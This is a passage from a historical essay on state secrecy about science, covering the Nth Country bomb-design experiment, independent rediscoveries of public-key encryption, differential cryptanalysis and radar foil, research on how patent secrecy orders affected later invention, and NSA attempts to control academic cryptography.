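The courts had kept the article out of print for a little over six months. Hansen's letter shows that a second outsider could arrive at much the same information, but it is imperfect evidence of independent rediscovery because he wrote it after months of publicity about the case, when he knew that the government considered Morland's version worth suppressing. The letter is better evidence of a practical weakness in injunctions. The order bound the magazine and people working with it, not a stranger in California, and the government would have needed to find and sue each new author before publication.

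### Few cases, but not little effect

No court has fully tested whether the born secret doctrine is constitutional. Warren ruled on a preliminary injunction, which required the government to show only that it was likely to win. He relied on written affidavits and did not hold a trial, and the appeal ended before higher courts could review his reasoning. Parker says the opinion continues to provide precedent. Other judges may find it persuasive, but a district judge's ruling does not bind them. The later encryption decisions in *Bernstein* and *Junger* concerned export rules, not the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher expect a law classifying AI research to face the same demanding standard for prior restraints.

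Prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are also rare. Mark and Scher explain that a trial may force the government to reveal more secrets as evidence, so officials often discipline leakers internally. Even when a case involves Restricted Data, prosecutors may prefer the Espionage Act. They used it in 2008 against Ben-Ami Kadish, an American accused of giving Israel about 150 documents, some containing Restricted Data on nuclear weapons.

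Most of the law's effect therefore occurs outside court. *Scientific American*, the centrifuge companies and the owners of SILEX all complied without a judge's order. The director of classification who corrected Secrecy News described "a long history" of officials telling private researchers that their work needed review. Most companies in this field need government licences, contracts or materials, and few would risk losing them, and possibly going to prison, to test a constitutional argument. *The Progressive* was unusual because it wanted the confrontation. Other researchers may have avoided such subjects altogether, leaving no record of what they decided not to study or publish.

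## Can outsiders work out a secret for themselves?

Howard Morland worked out the main idea of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and published sources, but nobody had planned his search as a test. The closest thing to a planned test began in May 1964, when the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design an atomic bomb without any secret information.

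### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to write about the "Nth country", the next state that might get the bomb. Livermore named its experiment after this term. Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), which the government has released with heavy cuts, gives the rules. The aim was to find out whether a few well-trained people could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. A small number of the bombs had to be enough to change a small nation's foreign relations.

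David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden, an army officer who had written his thesis on liquid helium, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember hearing of implosion. He had crammed nuclear physics for his job interview and thought it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew.

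The main rules were these:

1. The physicists could use any unclassified source, but had to record where each piece of information came from.
2. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised.
3. When they needed an experiment or a large computation, they described exactly what they wanted. Senior staff played the part of the country's support groups and sent back results.
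4. They were to assume that the country could make any material into any shape.

The physicists also needed security clearances, because their own notebooks were born secret.

The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but the physicists took two and a half, completing their report in December 1966 after three person-years of work. The experiment ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test of the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the technical side, told the physicists that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

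Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design were more critical. They used computer programs that the designers did not have, got different values for some quantities, and thought the designers had no good reason to be confident about the size of the explosion. Government censors have removed the report's main conclusions, so outsiders cannot check how serious the errors were.

A determined country might have finished sooner. Dobson and Pipkorn worked half-time, and the team put off some requests for fear of looking foolish. They also chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was a more appealing problem, and said they could have finished the simpler one much earlier. The reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

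But the physicists also had help that few small countries could have matched. They could use the laboratory's computers and get expert answers to their questions. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Working inside a weapons laboratory also gave them accidental clues, which they listed in the report. Once, seminar notices went out before anyone had declassified them, and the physicists learned from the commotion that a certain material mattered to the laboratory.

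The rule about materials spared the team the work that had taken the Soviet Union and Britain years. It never had to find uranium, run a reactor or discover that a part kept cracking. Livermore estimated that a typical plutonium plant would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. When Frank briefed officials on the results, he said that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer than a set of blueprints.

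The experiment was a single trial with no comparison group, but its one success shows the task was possible. By the mid-1960s, secrecy about the basic design could not stop a small, able team with good support. The result is weaker evidence about 1945 because, as the physicists pointed out, they knew a bomb would work and could read twenty years of later publications on explosives, shock waves and reactors, unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos.

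### Public-key encryption, invented twice

Some secrets have been tested in a similar way by accident, when a second group discovered them independently. If both groups left dated records, historians can measure how long rediscovery took.

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, a number that both locks and unlocks a message. Armed forces had to deliver huge quantities of keys safely. Public-key encryption avoids the need to share a secret key by using two numbers. The recipient publishes one, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret the other, which unlocks it.

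James Ellis had the idea of encrypting messages between people who share no secret while working at the British government's Communications-Electronics Security Group, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone, including him, had thought this obviously impossible, so nobody had a reason to look for it. Then he came across a 1944 report from the Bell telephone company describing a call in which the recipient adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards. An eavesdropper cannot make out the speech, even though the two parties share no secret. Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way. In bed one night he proved within minutes that they could in principle, and he set out the proof in a secret paper in January 1970.

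He left the practical method to better number theorists, and Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from a very large product is hard. With tiny numbers, Cocks's method works like this:

1. The recipient chooses the primes 3 and 5 and publishes their product, 15.
2. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 15th power, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, which is 8.
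3. The recipient raises 8 to the 7th power and divides by 15. The remainder is 2, the original message.

The recipient uses the two primes to find the unlocking power, 7. An eavesdropper can easily split 15 into 3 and 5, but factoring the product becomes impractical when the primes are long enough.

Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson later devised a way for two people to create a shared secret key by exchanging messages in public. Each person raises an agreed number to a secret power, divides by another agreed number, and sends the other person the remainder. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, divides as before, and keeps the remainder. Both end up with the same number, which is the key.

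The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did not know of the British work, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. They presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976, and in November they published Williamson's method with one small restriction. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the method now called RSA, of which Cocks's is a special case. GCHQ began releasing its papers in December 1997, and Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

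The open researchers got from the idea to a practical method faster than GCHQ did. GCHQ needed almost four years after Ellis's proof, while academics needed ten months after the idea was stated publicly. Publication probably helped, because anyone interested could try the problem, whereas Ellis could show it only to cleared colleagues. In October 1977 Hellman and Ralph Merkle also presented a kind of public-key method that GCHQ had not found, based on the "knapsack" problem, though methods of this kind turned out to be weak.

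### The attack that IBM kept quiet

Differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, stayed secret much longer. An attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the encrypted versions differ. Many ciphers scramble a message in repeated rounds and mix in the secret key at each one. Because the machine uses the same key for both messages, mixing it in doesn't change the difference between them. Some differences then appear in the output more often than they would by chance, and with enough pairs these patterns reveal parts of the key.

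IBM's researchers knew of this attack by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team chose the cipher's internal tables to resist the attack. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, IBM decided not to explain these choices. An explanation would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and so weakened the American lead in cryptography.

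The government published the cipher, so anyone could study the tables. Many people suspected that the silence about the tables' design concealed a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the designers read messages. The secrecy therefore reduced public trust in the standard, although the tables made it stronger.

The attack became public in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of its ideas to break a simple version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher. The next year Adi Shamir, who had been working with Eli Biham, demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES but did not explain his method. Sean Murphy published the technique in 1990, in an attack on another version of FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's papers followed soon after. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* presents it as a general attack on this type of cipher. The full DES resisted it well. Biham and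 Shamir estimated that an attacker would need the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages.

### Foil strips over Hamburg

During the Second World War, Britain and Germany both thought of the same way to defeat radar and hid it from each other. Radar detects an aircraft by its echo. A thin metal strip about half as long as the radar's wavelength gives a strong echo for its size, so a cloud of falling strips can look like a bomber. The British called the technique Window and the Germans called it Düppel.

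Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate*, writes that he suggested Window, the foil strips dropped to confuse radar, to a government committee in 1937 at the prompting of the physicist Frederick Lindemann. The experts were doubtful, and thorough trials did not take place until early 1942. The first experiment was simple. According to IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2020), Joan Curran, the physicist who did much of the development, recalled cutting up copper foil and trying it one Saturday morning at a radar station, with a spectacular effect on the display.

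British bomber crews wanted Window at once, but the commanders of the fighter defences feared that Germany would copy it and bomb British cities again. Churchill and his commanders approved it in June 1943, and the air force first used it in a raid on Hamburg the following month. British bomber losses then fell to nearly half their previous level for some months.

German scientists already understood the strips. *Düppel considerations*, a page on German radar history, reproduces a wartime timetable that dates an engineer's description of the technique to August 1941, though the year may be a typing error. By October 1942 the German air ministry was calling for immediate countermeasures. According to Churchill, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, impounded the papers on a proposal to use the strips and forbade anyone to mention it, because he feared that Britain would learn from it.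 German engineers worked on a defence but did not demonstrate an improved radar until August 1943, about two weeks after the Hamburg raid.

British secrecy thus failed to keep the idea from Germany, but it may have delayed German use of it. Churchill's advisers guessed that the Germans had thought of the strips. They decided to use them anyway because Germany's bomber force had declined, so imitation would do less harm. Waiting meant heavier British bomber losses, since the experts expected Window to cut them by more than a third. Churchill judged that Britain had released it at about the right time, but he was defending his own decision.

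American work on the strips does not count as another rediscovery. Fred Terman, who founded the laboratory that developed them, had learned of the British experiments on a visit in 1942, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023).

### The rediscoveries nobody hears about

| Secret | First known | Found by others | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
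| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with a product of primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Creating a shared key in public | Between 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to nearly 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988 to 1990 | At least 14 to 16 years |
| Foil strips against radar | 1937 | By 1941 or 1942 | At most 4 or 5 years |

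Every secret in the table is one that somebody else found, so averaging these intervals would not show how long secrets normally last. Discovery by others is often the reason the public hears of the original at all. Ellis says that cryptographers normally get permission to reveal a secret only after keeping it clearly brings no further benefit. GCHQ released its work two decades after the academics published theirs, and Coppersmith explained IBM's design only after Biham and Shamir's papers appeared.

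Suppose an agency holds ten secret methods and outsiders find two of them within five years. The agency may eventually admit to those two and go on using the other eight. A historian who sees only the two will conclude that secrets last less than five years. In a real example of this uncertainty from Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES, and Coppersmith did not answer. He may have been keeping a stronger attack secret, or he may have had a habit of not discussing such things.

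Secrets can also look safer in the historical record than they were, because a rival may rediscover one and keep it secret too. Churchill says the British learned of the German proposal only after the war. If Göring's papers had burned, historians might now think Britain had kept Window secret until it was used over Hamburg.

### What speeds up rediscovery

The number of people searching seems to matter. GCHQ's few mathematicians took years over a problem that academics solved in months once it was public. The comparison is rough because the mathematicians at GCHQ had other duties and the academics may have had better luck.

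A clue helps most when it shows people which question to ask. Ellis needed only minutes for his proof once the Bell report had persuaded him that secure messages might be possible without a shared key. The tables in DES were a weaker clue. Researchers knew that the tables hid a secret and worked out several of the design rules from them, but the attack that those rules were meant to defeat did not appear in print until thirteen years after the government adopted the cipher.

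People can discard wrong ideas quickly when tests are easy to run. A mathematician can check an encryption method with pencil and paper, and Curran could test her foil in a morning. Easy tests do not guarantee a fast search, since anyone with a computer could have experimented on DES and progress was still slow. But difficult tests almost certainly slow a search. The Livermore physicists got their test results by sending a written request to the laboratory's staff, whereas a foreign team would have had to build the equipment and run the tests.

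## What secrecy orders on patents did to later invention

Patent records can help show what secrecy usually does to later research, which a few cases of rediscovery, such as public-key encryption, cannot. American officials have made thousands of inventions secret and later released many of them, and researchers can compare these with similar inventions in the same fields that stayed public.

To get a patent, an inventor must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. In return, the inventor can stop others from using the invention for a number of years. While a secrecy order is in force, the public cannot read the explanation, and the inventor has no patent to enforce or license.

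### From application to release

The patent office screens every application for security risks. Robert Stoll, a former commissioner, said that this work involves only a few dozen of some 10,000 employees, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The screeners use a list of sensitive subjects to decide which applications to send to defence agencies. The government keeps the current list secret, and the last readable version dates from 1971. That version included inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons, according to Nestor (2026) in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. An inventor may therefore have no warning that an application is at risk.

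USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three kinds of secrecy orders. The mildest lets the inventor use the technical data widely and file in certain foreign countries, but forbids disclosures that would break export rules. Another treats the application like any other classified document. A general order covers the remaining cases. Examiners keep working on the application until they find that it deserves a patent, then stop.

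Inventors also need a licence to seek patents abroad. The patent office treats each American application as a request for that licence, and it does not forward an international application while a secrecy order is in force.

Agencies can keep renewing a secrecy order until they decide that disclosure would no longer do harm. The patent office passes inventors' petitions for release to the defence agency for a decision, and expects only about five a year. Inventors can sue for compensation, but a 1980 House of Representatives report called this right "more illusory than real", as Nestor recounts.

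Once a secrecy order ends, the patent office can grant the patent. But when the Federation of American Scientists asked about the inventions released from secrecy in 2018, the office had no record of a patent on any of them. Some applications may still have been pending, and some inventors may have lost interest in old technology.

The latest official figures come from the patent office by way of the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

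| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New secrecy orders rose almost eightfold in four years, and the navy and air force requested 281 of the 356 issued in 2024. The figures come with no explanation for the rise. An unsigned web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, lists 102 new orders and 6,543 in force for 2025. This is consistent with the official series, but the page cites no official source. Most orders cover inventions the government helped fund, but some have surprised private inventors, as the 1978 orders on cryptographic inventions did.

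### Eleven thousand wartime orders

Congress first allowed secrecy orders near the end of the First World War and revived them in July 1940. At first, an inventor who disclosed a secret invention risked losing only the patent. A year later, Congress added prison terms and fines and barred inventors from filing abroad without permission.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) reconstructs how the wartime programme worked. Examiners forwarded sensitive applications to a special office, where staff from four agencies reviewed them. Any one agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift an order, which could take two to six months. Inventors could not appeal. A wartime official wrote that the "natural tendency" was to be cautious.

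Army lawyers counted 11,182 secrecy orders by mid-June 1945, and the final total was probably about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 patent applications. At the peak, officials issued secrecy orders on more than half of the applications in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. They lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

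The wartime power was due to lapse when the United States made peace with Japan, which would have ended the remaining secrecy orders. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to keep them in force, and added yearly renewal and a right of appeal. The government has since used the power much more sparingly. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

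In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy to inventions of economic importance. Industry groups replied that this would deprive inventors of technical information and discourage research. Officials discussing a peacetime secrecy programme in August 1945 had similarly feared that it would drive invention underground.

### Comparing long secrecy with short

Gross tested such fears using records of nearly 2.5 million patents from 1920 to 1979. From wartime files, he identified 8,475 secret applications, about three quarters of the total. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He also found some 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. He excluded Manhattan Project patents because officials had exempted them from the mass release.

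He measured later invention mainly by citations, the references in a patent to earlier patents on related technology. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Officials had picked out important inventions for secrecy, so the higher count does not show that secrecy helped.

The mass release allowed a better test because an application from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same class and filing year, and checked whether the secret patents filed earlier did worse in this comparison than those filed later.

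This comparison assumes that officials chose inventions in much the same way throughout the war. The share of reviewed applications they made secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945. If reviewers had become less selective, the later secret patents would be weaker, and the harm from long secrecy would look smaller than it was. If examiners had begun forwarding only stronger inventions, the harm could look larger. Patent length and other traits that predict citations changed little, which suggests neither problem was severe.

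### Firms and their products

Companies and other patent owners that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there. Gross's estimate implies that an owner whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret was 27 percentage points less likely to file any patent in that field in 1946–50 than an owner with almost none made secret. The estimate allows for owners' records in the early 1930s, and its 95 percent range is wide, from about 9 to 45 points. The estimate for 1956–60 was still about 25 points.

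Firms that did research for the wartime government showed no clear effect. They had a government customer, and they could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Owners with fewer than 20 prewar patents had a much larger drop of 67 points in 1946–50. But the same calculation shows a 27-point drop in 1935–39, before the orders began. The earlier estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance, but some of these owners may have been leaving their fields anyway.

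A firm that stops patenting may go on inventing and keep the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks many firms did cut or redirect their research. His reason is that earlier work suggests large firms are more likely to switch to trade secrets, yet large firms changed their patenting less. The inference is reasonable, but patent data cannot confirm it.

The evidence on commercial use comes from one company, Du Pont, which had more patents and more secrecy orders than any other American chemical manufacturer. Gross took 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in five Du Pont product catalogues. The catalogues included about 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed. They included almost none of the terms from secret patents in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.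 The orders probably delayed some products, though customers may have found substitutes.

### Follow-on invention and disclosure in wartime

Across all wartime patents, longer secrecy had no detectable effect on whether later patents cited the invention. Gross finds an effect only when he separates the government's research contractors from everyone else. Among non-contractors, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive any citation than patents that officials had reviewed and left open, though the margin of error was about as large. The disadvantage shrank for later filings and then reversed. By his estimate, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940, and received about 1.65 times as many citations.

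Secrecy mainly reduced an invention's chance of attracting one or two citations, and Gross found no clear effect on its chance of attracting many. The effect was also temporary. Patents filed three or four years after an invention were less likely to cite it if it had been secret for longer, but the difference faded among patents filed later. Gross calls this a "missing generation" of follow-on invention. The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so his data exclude most of what inventors did during the war.

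He also checked whether the orders kept technology out of public view by tracking 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945. He used titles because scanning errors make full texts unreliable for dating new words, for example by putting "radar" in nineteenth-century patents on washing machines. Relative to words from open patents, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books before 1945 than they had been before the war. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years.

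This is good evidence that the information stayed out of print, but the patent orders were not the only cause, because military classification covered many of the same subjects and also loosened when the war ended. Books and patents also do not show what an enemy learned from spies or discovered independently, as German engineers did with foil strips against radar.

### Secrecy since 1951

The peacetime orders let researchers compare secret inventions with fully disclosed ones, rather than with ones kept secret for less time. Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, looked at the older patents that each secret invention had cited. If secrecy interrupts a line of research, fewer new patents should cite those older ones while the order lasts.

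The study began with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that agencies had made secret and later released. Matching produced two groups of older patents. Inventions that stayed secret for at least three years had built on the 505 patents in the first group, and inventions that stayed open had built on the 1,244 in the second. The two groups matched in technology and filing year, and each had averaged 2.81 citations before the secrecy began.

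During the secrecy period, new patents made 372 citations for every 100 older patents in the open group and 233 for every 100 in the secret group, a difference of 139. After adjusting for small differences between the groups, the estimate is 135 fewer citations, with a 95 percent range of about 88 to 183. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report this main result as a 41 percent fall because they divide by 331, the average for both groups together. Measured against the open group's 372, the fall is about 36 percent. A statistical model better suited to counts gives a smaller loss of about 95 citations per 100 patents.

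One new patent can cite several older ones, so the 135 missing citations do not equal 135 missing inventions. The gap kept growing after release and reached about 248 citations per hundred patents within five years, so later inventors did not make up the loss in that time.

Other tests support the result. Orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect, as expected, because the patent office then published applications only when it granted a patent, which usually took about two years anyway. The number of patents with similar wording also fell, though by only about a quarter. Citations fell among both defence contractors and other firms, so defence companies avoiding the patent office does not fully explain the result.

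De Rassenfosse and colleagues also found that distance mattered. There was no clear loss among inventors within 500 kilometres of the older patent's owner, but a substantial one among those farther away. Nearby inventors may share contacts and work on similar problems, while distant ones depend more on written descriptions. The researchers could not separate the effect of withholding the patent document from that of blocking talks, papers and trade shows, because a secrecy order does both.

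They did not measure duplicated work, in which people spend money reinventing something already secret. They point to studies of faster patent publication for evidence on that. One began as *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018), which examines a law that shortened the secrecy of American applications by about two years. Duplication may also hide part of the loss in citations, because someone who unknowingly reinvents a secret device may cite the same older patents, and that repeated work is then counted as new invention.

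### What the estimates leave out

Patents omit most practical skill, failed experiments and inventions that companies never try to patent. The peacetime study also covers only inventions that agencies eventually released and that became patents. Thousands of orders are still in force, and the inventions under them may be more sensitive than those in the sample.

It is also uncertain how much the country as a whole lost from the wartime secrecy orders. Gross found that the technologies with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war. Some firms may have moved their research to other useful subjects, and competitors may have filled the gaps they left.

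Neither study measures the military benefit of secrecy. Measuring it would require knowing whether an enemy would have read a given patent, could have built the device, would have invented it anyway and would have gained much from using it. The two studies therefore give a rough estimate of the harm from secrecy but don't show whether the benefit outweighed it. It might have for a radar component but not for an inflatable boat, and an average over hundreds or thousands of patents hides such differences.

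## Cryptography: paper review, export rules and the courts

Some of the private inventors who received unexpected secrecy orders in 1978 were working on encryption. Until the 1970s, the NSA, the government's signals intelligence agency, had done almost all the work in this field. Few people outside government used encryption, so the agency had needed no special law to control research. Then banks and companies began sending valuable data between computers, and academics took up the subject. Over the next 25 years the government tried to control encryption through grant conditions, secrecy orders, voluntary review of papers, export controls, and an encryption chip that let police listen in.

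### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to the institute that federal rules on arms exports covered encryption, and that it and its authors might face prosecution. The institute had published papers by Martin Hellman of Stanford University, who had described public-key encryption with Whitfield Diffie the year before. It was also planning a symposium at Cornell University for that October. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

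Pierce (1984) explains in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the export rules put encryption devices and technical data about them on the same list as weapons, even if the data were not secret. Sharing such data with a foreigner counted as an export, so a talk at Cornell could break the law if a foreigner was in the audience. A wilful violation carried a fine of up to $100,000, two years in prison, or both.

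Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Three days before the symposium, Schwartz concluded that publishing was lawful. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Hellman recalled him adding that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Schwartz advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own work, because they were not Stanford employees and a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. The students wanted to speak anyway but changed their minds after talking to their families. At the Cornell symposium, they stood on the stage while Hellman gave their papers, and the government took no action.

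The NSA said that Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed, though others at the agency had also been considering using the arms rules to stop publication. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the president's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint on the ideas of private scientists. Their opinion was internal and not binding, so the rules stayed in force. Pierce reports that in August 1982 three government departments got more than a hundred unclassified papers withdrawn from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego by threatening to apply the same rules.

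### Secrecy orders and research grants

In October 1977 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, applied through a university foundation for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later the Patent Office put the device under a secrecy order. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) says that the office did not justify the order or tell Davida how long it would last or whether he could appeal.

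Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a secrecy order the same month. They had invented the Phasorphone, an inexpensive voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio that they could adapt for telephones. Several companies were already interested in it. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the inventors' lawyers learned that the NSA had requested the order.

Both groups protested, and newspapers took up their cases. Davida's chancellor appealed to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had paid for his research. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978, calling it a "bureaucratic snafu", and Nicolai's in October. Wartime inventors had often waited years for release, but Davida's group waited two months and Nicolai's six, probably because they had publicity and, in Davida's case, the support of a university. No court ruled on either order.

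The NSA also tried to influence research before it began. In 1975 it claimed that it alone could fund work on cryptography, but the NSF's lawyers found no basis for this. From 1977 the foundation let the NSA comment on grant proposals but would not accept objections without reasons. Later events suggest that this did not give the NSA control of the foundation's cryptography grants, although Pierce thinks it did. The NSA approved the proposal from Ronald Rivest that led to the RSA method. According to an internal agency history, reviewers missed the threat because the proposal's wording was too general.

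In 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals from Rivest and his colleague Leonard Adleman, and offered to discuss funding the work instead. Adleman feared his results would then become classified. The NSF eventually funded both men. Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation any results that might need classification, and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, negotiated different wording for his grant. It considered the condition unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

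### Inman's case for limits

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. In early 1979 he gave the first public speech by a director of the agency. He said that some people thought the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little" (quoted in Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*).

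He and other officials feared three kinds of harm. Foreign governments might adopt published methods that the NSA could not break. They might learn from a paper that their existing codes were weak, and replace them. Research might also expose weaknesses in American codes. The last danger was serious because a theoretical advance could shorten the working life of machines that would take decades to replace. Wallerstein notes that some American machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, while the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

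Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies win the war. But he argued in a memo to Schwartz that weak commercial encryption had since become a security threat of its own. A report for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, similarly argued that people other than soldiers and diplomats now had a serious need for good cryptography. This puzzled Inman at first, because the only private customers he knew of were drug dealers. He went to California to ask the researchers why they cared, and they told him companies would soon need encryption that the government was not going to provide.

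Inman first sought a law, and his staff drafted a bill that would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for violators. The bill had no chance because Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade. Hellman said that even with a law, researchers would give a hundred talks before they submitted a paper. Inman then turned to voluntary restraint.

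### How voluntary review worked

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had obtained a clearance to see the secret evidence. In 1981 they proposed a trial of voluntary prepublication review:

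1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and announce which subjects it wanted to see.
2. An author would send a paper to the agency and to a journal at the same time.
3. The agency would return it promptly with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and explain them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
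5. The author and the journal could ignore the outcome.

This was weaker than Gregory Breit's wartime arrangement, in which journals held back sensitive papers on fission. Davida was the only member to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real code systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. He also thought that spying on private companies' data was a greater danger to the country than open research. He said the NSA itself would remain effective only if the field was free to progress.

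Sources from the period give different counts of the papers the NSA received. Foley reports 25 by March 1982. Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, gives 35 by 1982, and Wallerstein, writing that year, gives about 46. These may be running totals from different months. Landau and Wallerstein agree that the NSA objected to only two papers, and Wallerstein says that everyone concerned was satisfied with the outcomes. By January 1988 the agency had received more than 500 papers. It would no longer give exact figures, but said it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had decided not to publish because of an NSA request.

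Pierce judged in 1984 that the scheme had failed, and quoted a description of it as "all but officially ignored". That is hard to reconcile with the 46 papers, a large share of a field that published fewer than a hundred a year in the early 1980s. The low rate of objections is weaker evidence that the field produced few dangerous results, because an author who expected an objection could choose not to submit the paper. The NSA worried about this too, fearing that a "blockbuster" paper might get past the system, and it disliked reviewing papers that journals already had.

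Researchers' relations with the NSA became friendly enough that the agency apparently once helped to remove a secrecy order. In 1986 Adi Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret code that identified them. Neither an eavesdropper nor a dishonest shopkeeper who took part in the exchange could impersonate them afterwards. The inventors applied for an American patent in July, and in January 1987 the Patent Office imposed secrecy at the army's request. By then they had spoken about the work in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at an international congress of mathematicians. American colleagues and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA, and the government withdrew the order within two days. The official reason was that the inventors were not American. The NSA would not comment,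 but Shamir publicly thanked its staff for their help. Landau suggests that the agency wanted to stay on good terms with researchers because it could follow the competition more easily if they sent it their papers.

Inman recalled that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as cryptography found more and more uses. But in 2026 the NSA reportedly persuaded AI companies to pause some research on breaking codes, according to *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026).

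### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

The dispute soon spread beyond cryptography. In 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, said that scientific communication had led to a "hemorrhage" of military data to America's opponents, according to American Scientist's *How Much Free Speech for Scientists?* (2000). The Defense Department and the NSF asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, chaired the academy's panel.

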